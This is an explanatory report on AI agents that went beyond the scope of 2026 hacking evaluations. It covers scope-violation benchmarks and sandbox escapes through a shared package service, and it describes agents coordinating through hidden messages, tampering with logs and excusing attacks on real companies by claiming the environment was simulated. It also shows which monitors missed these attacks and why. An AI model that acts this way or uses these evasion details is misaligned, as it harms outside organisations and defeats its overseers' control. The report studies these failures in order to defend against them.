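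The eight models broke scope in between 13% and 66% of runs. Those figures are somewhat too high, because a human expert agreed with only 36 of 50 violations the judge reported. Applying that error rate to all the judge's findings would lower the overall share of runs with a violation from 39% to about 32%. In the sample's other 50 transcripts, the expert found no violations that the judge had missed.

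More capable models did not consistently go out of scope more or less often than weaker ones. Without restrictions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71%. With restrictions, Opus 4.8 went out of scope in 30% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 66%. Trinity Large Thinking had the fewest violations, but it solved only 12% of the tasks without restrictions, so it may have stayed in scope partly because it lacked the ability to get out.

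Caldwell and colleagues also wrote each restriction both as a casual message and as a formal programme brief with rules of engagement. Averaged over the models, the style made no significant difference. Together with the ImpossibleBench results, this suggests that the content of an instruction matters more than its tone. The effective wording in ImpossibleBench told the agent what to do when it got stuck, while the formal brief only restated the prohibition more formally.

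### From simulations to real systems

These percentages don't predict how often agents will cause harm. The benchmarks remove every acceptable way to succeed, and Caldwell and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for tasks that also have a permitted solution. Anthropic's auditor goes further by trying to provoke the model. Nobody knows how often real users give agents an impossible task with unclear permissions.

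UK AISI's July test allows a rough comparison between simulated and real behaviour. With access to the real internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in about 21% of its runs. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, which drew on some of the behaviour seen in that test, it did something severely harmful in 82%. The two teams counted different things and used different tasks, so the roughly four-to-one ratio can't be used to convert simulated rates into real ones. But the simulation did show dangerous behaviour in a model that also behaved dangerously on the real internet.

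A harder problem is that when a model in a simulation says its surroundings are simulated, it is correct. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. It treated everything as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated.

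Those two newer models might behave well towards real people but attack invented ones. Or they might do what Mythos 5 did in the real incident and reason their way into believing they are in a simulation when the task requires it. The scenario cannot distinguish these possibilities because every run is in fact a simulation. Anthropic adds that some of its simulations may be recognizable as such, for instance because an AI wrote the messages from supposed humans and they read that way.

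Training may encourage the same assumption. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the websites or applications were fake. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox "anyway". This did no harm in training, but an agent that cannot reliably tell a sandbox from the real world could do the same with a real card.

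Resampling partly avoids this problem because most of the evidence in the transcript came from real systems. But it starts the model in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong. When Opus 5 continues the internal research model's attack, it may be following the pattern in the transcript rather than doing what it would have done if it had started the run itself. Conversely, a model might reject another model's reasoning more readily than its own. Most comparisons between models covered only a single turn, and a model that declines to attack on one turn could still attack on the next.

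Findings that are consistent across methods deserve the most confidence. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in every replay and in both simulations where Mythos 5 did harm, so it very probably is less reckless. Other rankings depend on the test. Sonnet 4.6 was much worse than Opus 4.8 at respecting boundaries in ScopeBench and in Anthropic's sandbox scenario, but better in the capture-the-flag scenario. A single score for behavior under pressure would hide that difference. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because AI graders produced most of the figures and people checked only some of them.

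Evaluators can at least measure how realistic a test seems to a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in the simulated role of a research assistant at a leading AI lab to test whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell evaluation from real deployment, and how inclined they were to do so. Reporting both helps readers judge how far to trust a good result, but a model that recognises the test may still behave differently elsewhere.

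Simulations also cover only the situations that somebody thought to simulate. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope, so its audits before release did not show how far Mythos 5 would go. Anthropic has since made its three scenarios a standard part of those audits. It is also adapting its tests to cover groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns, since models may behave differently there than alone in a short exercise.

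## Tests of whether monitors would have caught the failures

A developer that cannot predict what an agent will do can still try to catch misbehavior as it happens. In the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, no monitor stopped the agents in time, so both companies later ran several of their monitors on the transcripts. Some monitors caught every incident they were tested on, but one almost entirely missed the attack that Anthropic considers the most worrying of its incidents.

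### What a monitor can see

A language model that monitors another can read the other model's actions, its chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Developers also use ordinary security tools that track network traffic and access rights.

The chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but it can also be incomplete or wrong. Actions show what the agent did, but often not whether it had permission. In a hacking test, for example, the agent may use the same commands to attack the practice target and a stranger's website. Network traffic shows where data went, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Security tools of this kind raised the alarm at OpenAI on 19 July and at UK AISI on 28 July, before anyone did so from reading transcripts. These tools can also miss where traffic ends up. OpenAI's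 agents reached the internet through Artifactory, so a monitor that watched only each sandbox's own connections would have recorded traffic to an approved service.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. Agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their records, but OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Even an intact log can be misleading, since Greenblatt and the METR researchers found that in the transcripts where tampering succeeded, some recorded actions differed from those actually taken.

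When a monitor runs matters as much as the evidence it sees, because an offline monitor can only help people find harm after it happens and limit what follows. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six runs behind the first three incidents, and a 10% chance of including the single Mythos 5 run.

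### Missed cases and false alarms

Making a monitor more sensitive usually means that it catches more dangerous runs but also flags more harmless ones. When dangerous runs are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In this invented example, a developer carries out 100,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous, and can choose among three settings for its monitor:

| Setting | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
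|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 of 10 | 1,000 (1%) | 1% |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 100 (0.1%) | 7% |
| Strict | 5 of 10 | 10 (0.01%) | 33% |

The sensitive setting flags every dangerous run and only 1% of harmless ones, yet 99 of every 100 alarms are false. In general, if a fraction *p* of runs is dangerous, and the monitor flags a fraction *r* of dangerous runs and *f* of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on the ratio of *f* to *p*.

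At ten minutes per alarm, staff would need about 170 hours to review the sensitive setting's alarms. The strict setting's alarms would take two and a half hours, but that setting would miss half the dangerous runs. UK AISI faced this choice when it tuned its cheating monitor, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases.

The problem is worse for monitors that judge every action separately. In a harmless run of 1,900 actions, about the length of the Mythos 5 run, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of actions would raise 19 false alarms. If a single flag ends the run and errors are independent, then for 95% of such runs to finish, the monitor can wrongly flag at most about one action in 37,000.

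A common way to reduce false alarms is to have a second, more careful monitor check whatever the first one flags, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts. This removes many false alarms, but any dangerous runs the first monitor misses never reach the second. If each monitor independently catches 90% of dangerous runs, the two together catch 81%.

### Anthropic's replay of three incidents

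Anthropic tested three existing kinds of monitor on the incidents involving Mythos 5, the internal research model and Opus 4.7, but not on the January incident.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers on released models | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Action reviewer in Claude Code | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions |
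| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions with the model's reasoning visible, about 50% without | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

Anthropic tried the classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and each one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of every transcript, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. This perfect result is less informative than it looks, because the classifiers would have prevented the incidents by stopping the whole test. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

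This is good evidence that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack using a released Claude model. But it doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish an attack on a real company from a legitimate exercise, which is what an evaluator needs. OpenAI similarly found that its production safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe, and that finding has the same limitation.

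The action reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is more selective. It checks each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the reviewer prompts the user for instructions.

Whether the reviewer stops an attack depends on how often it denies actions and on what the agent does after a denial. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned its attack on the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic believes the reviewer would broadly have stopped Mythos 5, but says it did not test enough to know how often the model would have succeeded. The internal research model rarely continued after a denial, but the reviewer would have allowed 93% of its actions. Anthropic counts two of the three incidents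 as caught.

The cases differ more in how soon three denials in a row would occur than in their denial rates. If denials were independent, an agent would on average meet three in a row after about 7 actions at a 66% denial rate, 11 actions at 55%, and 3,100 actions at 7%, which is well above the number Mythos 5 took in its whole session. Real denials probably come in clusters, so a user might have been asked sooner, but no user is present in an unattended test.

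Anthropic suggests the figure was 7% because the run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise and the reviewer had instructions not to block such an exercise's intended activities. A reviewer would need much the same instructions in a hacking evaluation, or it would block the test, so 7% may be the most relevant of the three results for those evaluations.

The offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a general solution, since the monitor probably caught the internal research model only because that model had recognised the harm and described it. Developers should test monitors on transcripts with misleading reasoning, both with the reasoning shown and with it hidden. They should also publish how often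 the monitor flags harmless runs. The one per cent of the Mythos 5 run that was flagged still amounts to about 19 flags, and whether that should have counted as a warning depends on how many flags an ordinary run produces.

### OpenAI's claim and the problem of hindsight

Based on its replay, OpenAI says that if the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August had been running in July, the system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

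OpenAI does not say what would have triggered the page. According to its timeline, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, started their message board at 16:01 that day, and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert about either of the first two events would have given staff at least two and a half days before the Hugging Face breach. However, by 08:30 on 9 July agents had already run code in an application that another organisation hosted on the cloud platform Modal. An alert just over a day before the Hugging Face breach would have been too late to prevent the Modal intrusion.

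OpenAI also ran Codex's auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions, on some of the incident's transcripts. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it used or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

The main reason for caution is that OpenAI may have used the incident both to improve the system behind its paging claim and to test it. OpenAI writes in its public summary that it "specifically improved our monitor's recall" (the share of bad cases a monitor catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, using what its investigation had found. It was describing the monitor it used to review old transcripts, and does not say whether the system behind the paging claim had the same improvements. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed the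 claim, since checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

Anthropic's results give some idea of how much hindsight helps. Anthropic reports in its assessment, without giving figures, that the blocking monitors it built after the incidents "reliably" catch the same behaviour. The action reviewer, which Anthropic had not built for this specific failure, did very badly on the internal research model's run. The offline monitor did very badly on the Mythos 5 run, even though Anthropic had designed it to catch unusually reckless actions as well as sabotage. Existing monitors will probably not have been designed for new kinds of incident, so the action reviewer's results are likely to be a better guide to how they will perform than those of the new blocking monitors.

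Three incidents is also a very small sample. A monitor that catches all three could still miss up to 63% of similar incidents (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The test includes only incidents that someone had already found, in Anthropic's case by using AI models to search transcripts. Any incidents the search missed are not in the test, and they may be the ones a monitor is most likely to miss.

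A fairer test would freeze the monitor's design, then run it on incidents that weren't used to build it, mixed with harmless runs of the same kind. Anthropic could start with the January incident and the transcripts from UK AISI's July test, although its developers now know about both. Even a well-designed replay can't fully show what an agent would have done after a monitor intervened, so developers also need live tests in a closed environment.

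### Monitoring newer models

A monitor that works on July's transcripts may do worse on later models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. The researchers studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what they do write. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and some changes in model design improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but based on them, the researchers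 expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Monitors could instead read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that some monitors it runs in production already use tools that do this, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. The replays partly support this, especially the results for Mythos 5 and the internal research model. In the summer's incidents, though, what the monitors covered seems to have mattered at least as much as how good they were. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its internal coding agents rather than on research workloads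 such as its hacking tests.

### From an alert to a stopped run

An earlier page in July might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had traced a correct alert to ExploitGym on 27 June and let the test continue. The paging claim is only about detection, so its value depends on what the person paged would have done.

Agents can take many actions before people stop them. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which implies a rate of about 55 to 190 actions an hour. UK AISI ended its runs within an hour, during which a single agent working at that rate could take up to 190 more actions. OpenAI staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping their runs on 19 July, during which an agent could take roughly 300 to 1,000.

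It also matters who receives the alert. Security staff can recognise a break-in, but may not know what is normal in a hacking test. The people running the evaluation do know, but they lose their results if it stops. OpenAI now acknowledges that these incidents can require several kinds of specialist. By late August, it aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes and allowed those it paged to end an experiment. But it was still deciding who would have authority over other steps, such as isolating systems, telling affected companies and approving a restart. Restart approval matters because the attack on Hugging Face began after OpenAI had repaired Artifactory and restarted its tests.

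False alarms make reviewers less likely to respond well to real ones. At the sensitive setting in the invented example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time. In a related failure at Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

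A blocking monitor that ends the run automatically, as Anthropic's new one does, avoids both the delay and the temptation to dismiss the alert. It will also end some legitimate runs. This does less harm in a test than in a product, because the developer can usually run the test again. But it can distort the results. The runs that trigger the monitor are likely to be long attempts at difficult tasks, so leaving them out or counting them as failures could make a model look more or less capable than it is. Evaluators should report how many runs the monitor stopped, and on which tasks, alongside the score.

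## Protections adopted since the incidents

Anthropic's blocking monitor was one of many changes that developers announced in August 2026. OpenAI set out its plan on 26 August, in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic described its own changes on 31 August. In October, the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed with voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI, including current models.)

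The table lists the main measures, the failure each one answers, and its status when the document describing it came out.

| Measure | Failure it answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests | Escapes from closed sandboxes, as at OpenAI | In place |
| Anthropic's partners: no internet by default, verified before every evaluation | Connections left open at Irregular | In place |
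| Anthropic's partners: confirm that each task is solvable | Agents leaving the scope when stuck | In place |
| Anthropic's partners: state limits as instructions | Prompts that wrongly told models they were offline | In place |
| Anthropic: blocking monitor on internal hacking tests | Little live monitoring of evaluations | In place |
| OpenAI: virtual machines and two layers of network control for high-risk work | Agents that got past a single barrier | Under way |
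| OpenAI: isolate, restrict or replace shared services | Artifactory as a message board and a way out | Under way |
| OpenAI: pause activity that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes | The June decision to let a test continue | In place |
| OpenAI: end a run automatically if nobody answers a page | Slow human response | Planned |
| OpenAI: severity levels and clear authority over incidents | Warnings that did not reach the right people | Planned |
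| US agencies: single-use infrastructure, drills, channels for outside reports | Shared services, unprepared staff, victims with nobody to contact | Recommended |

OpenAI lists its security measures under the heading "Changes made", but the list includes tools it was still developing. Some of those tools may be complete by now.

### Isolation

Anthropic concedes that before July it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside it. If Irregular's environments had met this standard, none of Anthropic's four incidents could have reached a real company.

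When an evaluation needs the internet, as UK AISI's July test did, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. This condition is sensible but demanding, because monitors performed unevenly on the summer's transcripts. The partner practices were also incomplete in August, when Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without hacking safeguards and took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test.

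OpenAI had more layers of protection than Anthropic in July, but its report shows how an agent got past them through one shared service. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It got out only by going through Artifactory, the shared service, which had network access that the agent lacked.

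OpenAI's new design assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider computer cluster. Other controls should stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another system that is online ("transitive" access), except through a cached internet service for workflows that need it.

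The second network layer and the ban on transitive access probably matter more than the virtual machines. Agents had already escaped one virtual machine in July, and OpenAI's plan does not explain how the new ones differ. In the Trail of Bits experiment, GPT-5.6-Cyber also escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. However, the second network layer helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If one tool configures both, a single mistake in that tool could open both.

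OpenAI commits to isolating, restricting or replacing services that high-risk workloads can still reach, but it has not promised to remove the shared package service. Restriction alone has already failed once, after OpenAI discovered the June break-in on 5 July. OpenAI limited the requests that agents could make to Artifactory, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages there. The federal guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. A package service deleted after each run would leave nothing for agents in other runs to read, although it would cost more to operate.

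Anthropic's experience suggests that the choice of what to protect can matter as much as how strongly it is protected. In April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where the incidents happened.

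### Checks before a run

Anthropic's partners must now verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. This is stronger than checking the sandbox once, because a later edit can reopen a connection. It also makes one party clearly responsible for checking, which might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access.

Partners should also confirm that every task is "solvable in principle", since agents that cannot complete a task as intended often look for other ways to do it. Applying this rule strictly would take a lot of work for hard tests such as ExploitGym, whose designers do not have a working solution for every task.

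A check before the run can also miss a task that becomes impossible later. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down after 24 hours, and in another the model itself made its target unreachable. Evaluators need to keep checking during the run that the target works, and to give the agent a way to report when it doesn't.

OpenAI's plan of action focuses on testing the infrastructure and has no equivalent check on tasks. The testing tools use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in software, supporting services and configuration. OpenAI was still developing these tools in August and hopes to make the testing continuous. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and automatic probes that test whether its controls still work.

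The US agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. They advise using AI for this only where an agent that went out of scope could not harm critical systems. Anthropic advises its partners to run escape tests offline and ideally inside a second sandbox, which fits that condition.

### Instructions on scope

Every prompt in a partner's hacking test should now state the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic wants partners to phrase each limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim such as "You do not have internet access".

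The difference matters when the environment is faulty. If a connection works, the claim is false, but the agent still has a valid instruction to follow.

Clear instructions take little effort to add, and an explicit ban from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. They would have helped less at OpenAI, where many agents knew Hugging Face was out of scope.

OpenAI's plan contains no rule about test prompts. This omission seems strange because, in OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, using a product's harness and system prompt greatly reduced out-of-scope attacks.

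OpenAI relies more on changing the models. It plans to train them more widely on interactions between agents, so that they are harder to manipulate through messages whose source they cannot verify. It will also set thresholds for intervening while a model is still in training. These measures address the influence that agents had on one another in July, and could protect customers as well as tests. Showing that they work will take longer than it would for a new paragraph in a prompt.

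### Live monitoring

Anthropic's partners must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout a run. The monitor should have a description of the exercise's scope, and it should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside that scope. Irregular said that ordinary monitors flag almost everything in a legitimate hacking test, and describing the scope to the monitor should help with this.

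Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. The monitor is similar to the one for evaluations, but modified so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Without that change, a model might learn to hide the forbidden action instead of avoiding it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused, either for manual review or until an updated monitor was ready.

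OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also adding machine-level sensors, which do not depend on what a model writes.

Those sensors could become more important. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites warnings from safety researchers, including some who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, that changes to the chain of thought in OpenAI's Astra model could make abuse harder to detect. The changes could also make similar investigations harder. If the researchers are right, OpenAI has expanded a form of monitoring but weakened the evidence that the monitoring relies on.

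AI systems do most of this monitoring. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies rely on them almost entirely in test environments because people cannot read so much data. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. Companies could keep the automated monitoring and have people check samples, set the rules and respond to alarms.

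### Shutdown

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors identify worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. Staff had explained that day's alert correctly and still let the test continue. Read strictly, the rule would have required them to pause, because the alert was not false. But someone who considered network scanning normal in a hacking test might have called the alert a false positive. OpenAI needs to define "false positive" by whether the agent broke a rule, not by whether staff can explain its actions.

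The two stages together can take an hour. On 19 July, agents read stored secrets at an average of roughly 174 an hour, so even a team that met both targets could lose many secrets. OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page quickly. It is also developing a tool to stop all runs of a given kind across the company, which would help when hundreds of agents have joined the same attack.

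Anthropic's blocking monitor already ends the task before anyone responds. In August, Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those it had just introduced.

### Incident response

OpenAI is writing a protocol that will specify which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. Both had occurred by May, when an internal team saw the message board. The protocol will also set out who has authority over each step of the response.

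The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, even if no outsider is harmed. An attack caused by a hostile prompt does not count, because the prompt is an instruction. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. Under these definitions, the takeover of Artifactory on 26 June was a control incident, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face.

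*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists ten recommended practices, one of which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about before it restarted its tests on 7 July, so the value of this practice depends on how hard the developer looks for other flaws. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. In July, the leaders responsible for OpenAI's response did not know about the message board, so approval from someone more senior would have added little without better information.

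According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, after its July test UK AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts software projects, to remove what the agents had left there, suspend the account and notify affected users. The firm warns that other organisations may have no comparable process.

The guidance recommends that developers create channels through which outsiders can report incidents, and coordinate with those affected. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. A reporting channel helps only a victim who knows which developer to contact. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing whose model was responsible, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed their own break-ins.

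### Official responses

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an incident. The federal practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary.

Several policy researchers want to make reporting compulsory. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Mehta (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in both the developers' cybersecurity and AI regulation. A summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP lists containment standards, mandatory reporting and stronger evaluation requirements among the proposals. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into models that companies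 use only internally.

Mandatory reporting could discourage companies from looking for incidents if every discovery brought a lawsuit. A panel in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* discussed liability and safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that meet certain conditions. Anthropic's January incident would probably have stayed unknown without a voluntary search, so a reporting law should reward or require such searches.

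Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Homeland Security Department could order them to do so in an emergency. The bill was still in committee in early September.

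Such an order would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which ended a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The requirement to maintain a working shutdown system could be more useful than the government's power to order a shutdown, since a developer will usually learn of an incident before the government does.

As a separate approach, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to a report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Another article on his office's site describes a House bill that would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. That threshold would probably exclude small evaluation firms such as Irregular, whose environments were the common factor in four developers' incidents. Anthropic's contractual approach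 covers those firms, but only when they test Anthropic's models.

Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui pressed OpenAI, in a letter from Casar's office, to release the incident's logs publicly and answer a list of questions. OpenAI replied that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

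OpenAI did not supply the logs. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office called the response insufficient and said it revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Publishing raw logs could give attackers working methods and live credentials, but that is no reason to refuse lawmakers or an independent investigator a private copy.

The European Union already has some of the powers that US lawmakers are seeking. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents. But according to The Next Web, it is unsettled whether this duty covers the July attack, because OpenAI never put the research model on the market. Rules based on the sale of a model can fail to cover the period before release, when developers run it with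 the fewest safeguards.

More official guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, held before the incidents became public. Its priorities for future work include updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should share responsibility.

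### Is ordinary security practice enough?

Many security practitioners think that developers neglected basic precautions. Experts cited in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) say that companies can test models and largely control them with established security and policy measures. The opinion article *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) attributes the OpenAI attack to "Human failures all around", including safeguards that staff had switched off and tools that OpenAI supplied.

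This view explains most of what happened in 2026. A rule blocking outbound traffic would have kept the agents in Irregular's environments offline. OpenAI gave many runs the same Artifactory credential, which conflicts with the old principle of giving each user only the access it needs. Separate network controls limiting Artifactory to a few package registries would have made it much harder for the agents to reach Hugging Face through it. The federal guidance builds on existing cybersecurity practice, but adds that capable agents raise new problems.

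The harder question is whether organisations can keep applying ordinary practice well enough. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that people should expect, and even welcome, incidents like this as infrastructure grows more complicated. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about 10% of the machines on the internet in 1988 and led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The comparison is fair in that a warning can be valuable, but the companies that the agents attacked did not agree to provide one, and others can learn from an accident only if somebody discloses it.

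Some researchers want to test the most capable agents on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any outside system, so that containment doesn't depend on perfect configuration. An air gap would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face whatever flaws the agents found in Artifactory, but it would not have stopped them from leaving messages for one another or attacking other machines on the same network.

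An air gap is also hard to build because the model usually runs on servers outside the sandbox. Even Anthropic's strictest arrangement for partners keeps a connection to those servers. To remove that connection, a developer would have to put the servers inside the gap. An outside evaluator would then have to work at the developer's premises or get a copy of the model, which could be stolen. Staff would still carry software in and results out, and would have to treat anything an agent had written as potentially dangerous. These burdens seem reasonable for a few of the most dangerous tests, but not for every training run, and a test that depends on live websites could not use an air gap.

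Other researchers doubt that better security can keep up with the models. Ajeya Cotra describes a "losing battle", and Verma argues that containing an agent is not the same as controlling it. The federal guidance partly reflects their premise, since it advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations frequently. It recommends more layers of security and faster response, whereas the sceptics also want models that do not try to escape.

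## What a serious sandbox research programme would require

Stronger barriers and better-behaved models both depend on unfinished research. Developers cannot yet show that a sandbox will contain a very capable agent, or that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it. Several groups have published lists of the research they want done.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is the broadest list. It came from a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta acting in a personal capacity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* is a narrower call from a funder for environments in which researchers can study many agents at once. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), written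 with the research organisation RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, divides the problem of securing agents into smaller research problems. Developers and evaluators have added open problems they ran into themselves.

The Singapore Consensus has a section on "secure evaluation infrastructure", which protects a developer and an outside evaluator from each other, whereas a sandbox protects the outside world from the agent. Ideally it would be double-blind, meaning that the evaluator could not directly access the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the developer could not find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran. The Singapore Consensus considers such infrastructure possible, but says that what organisations have put in place falls short of what could be done.

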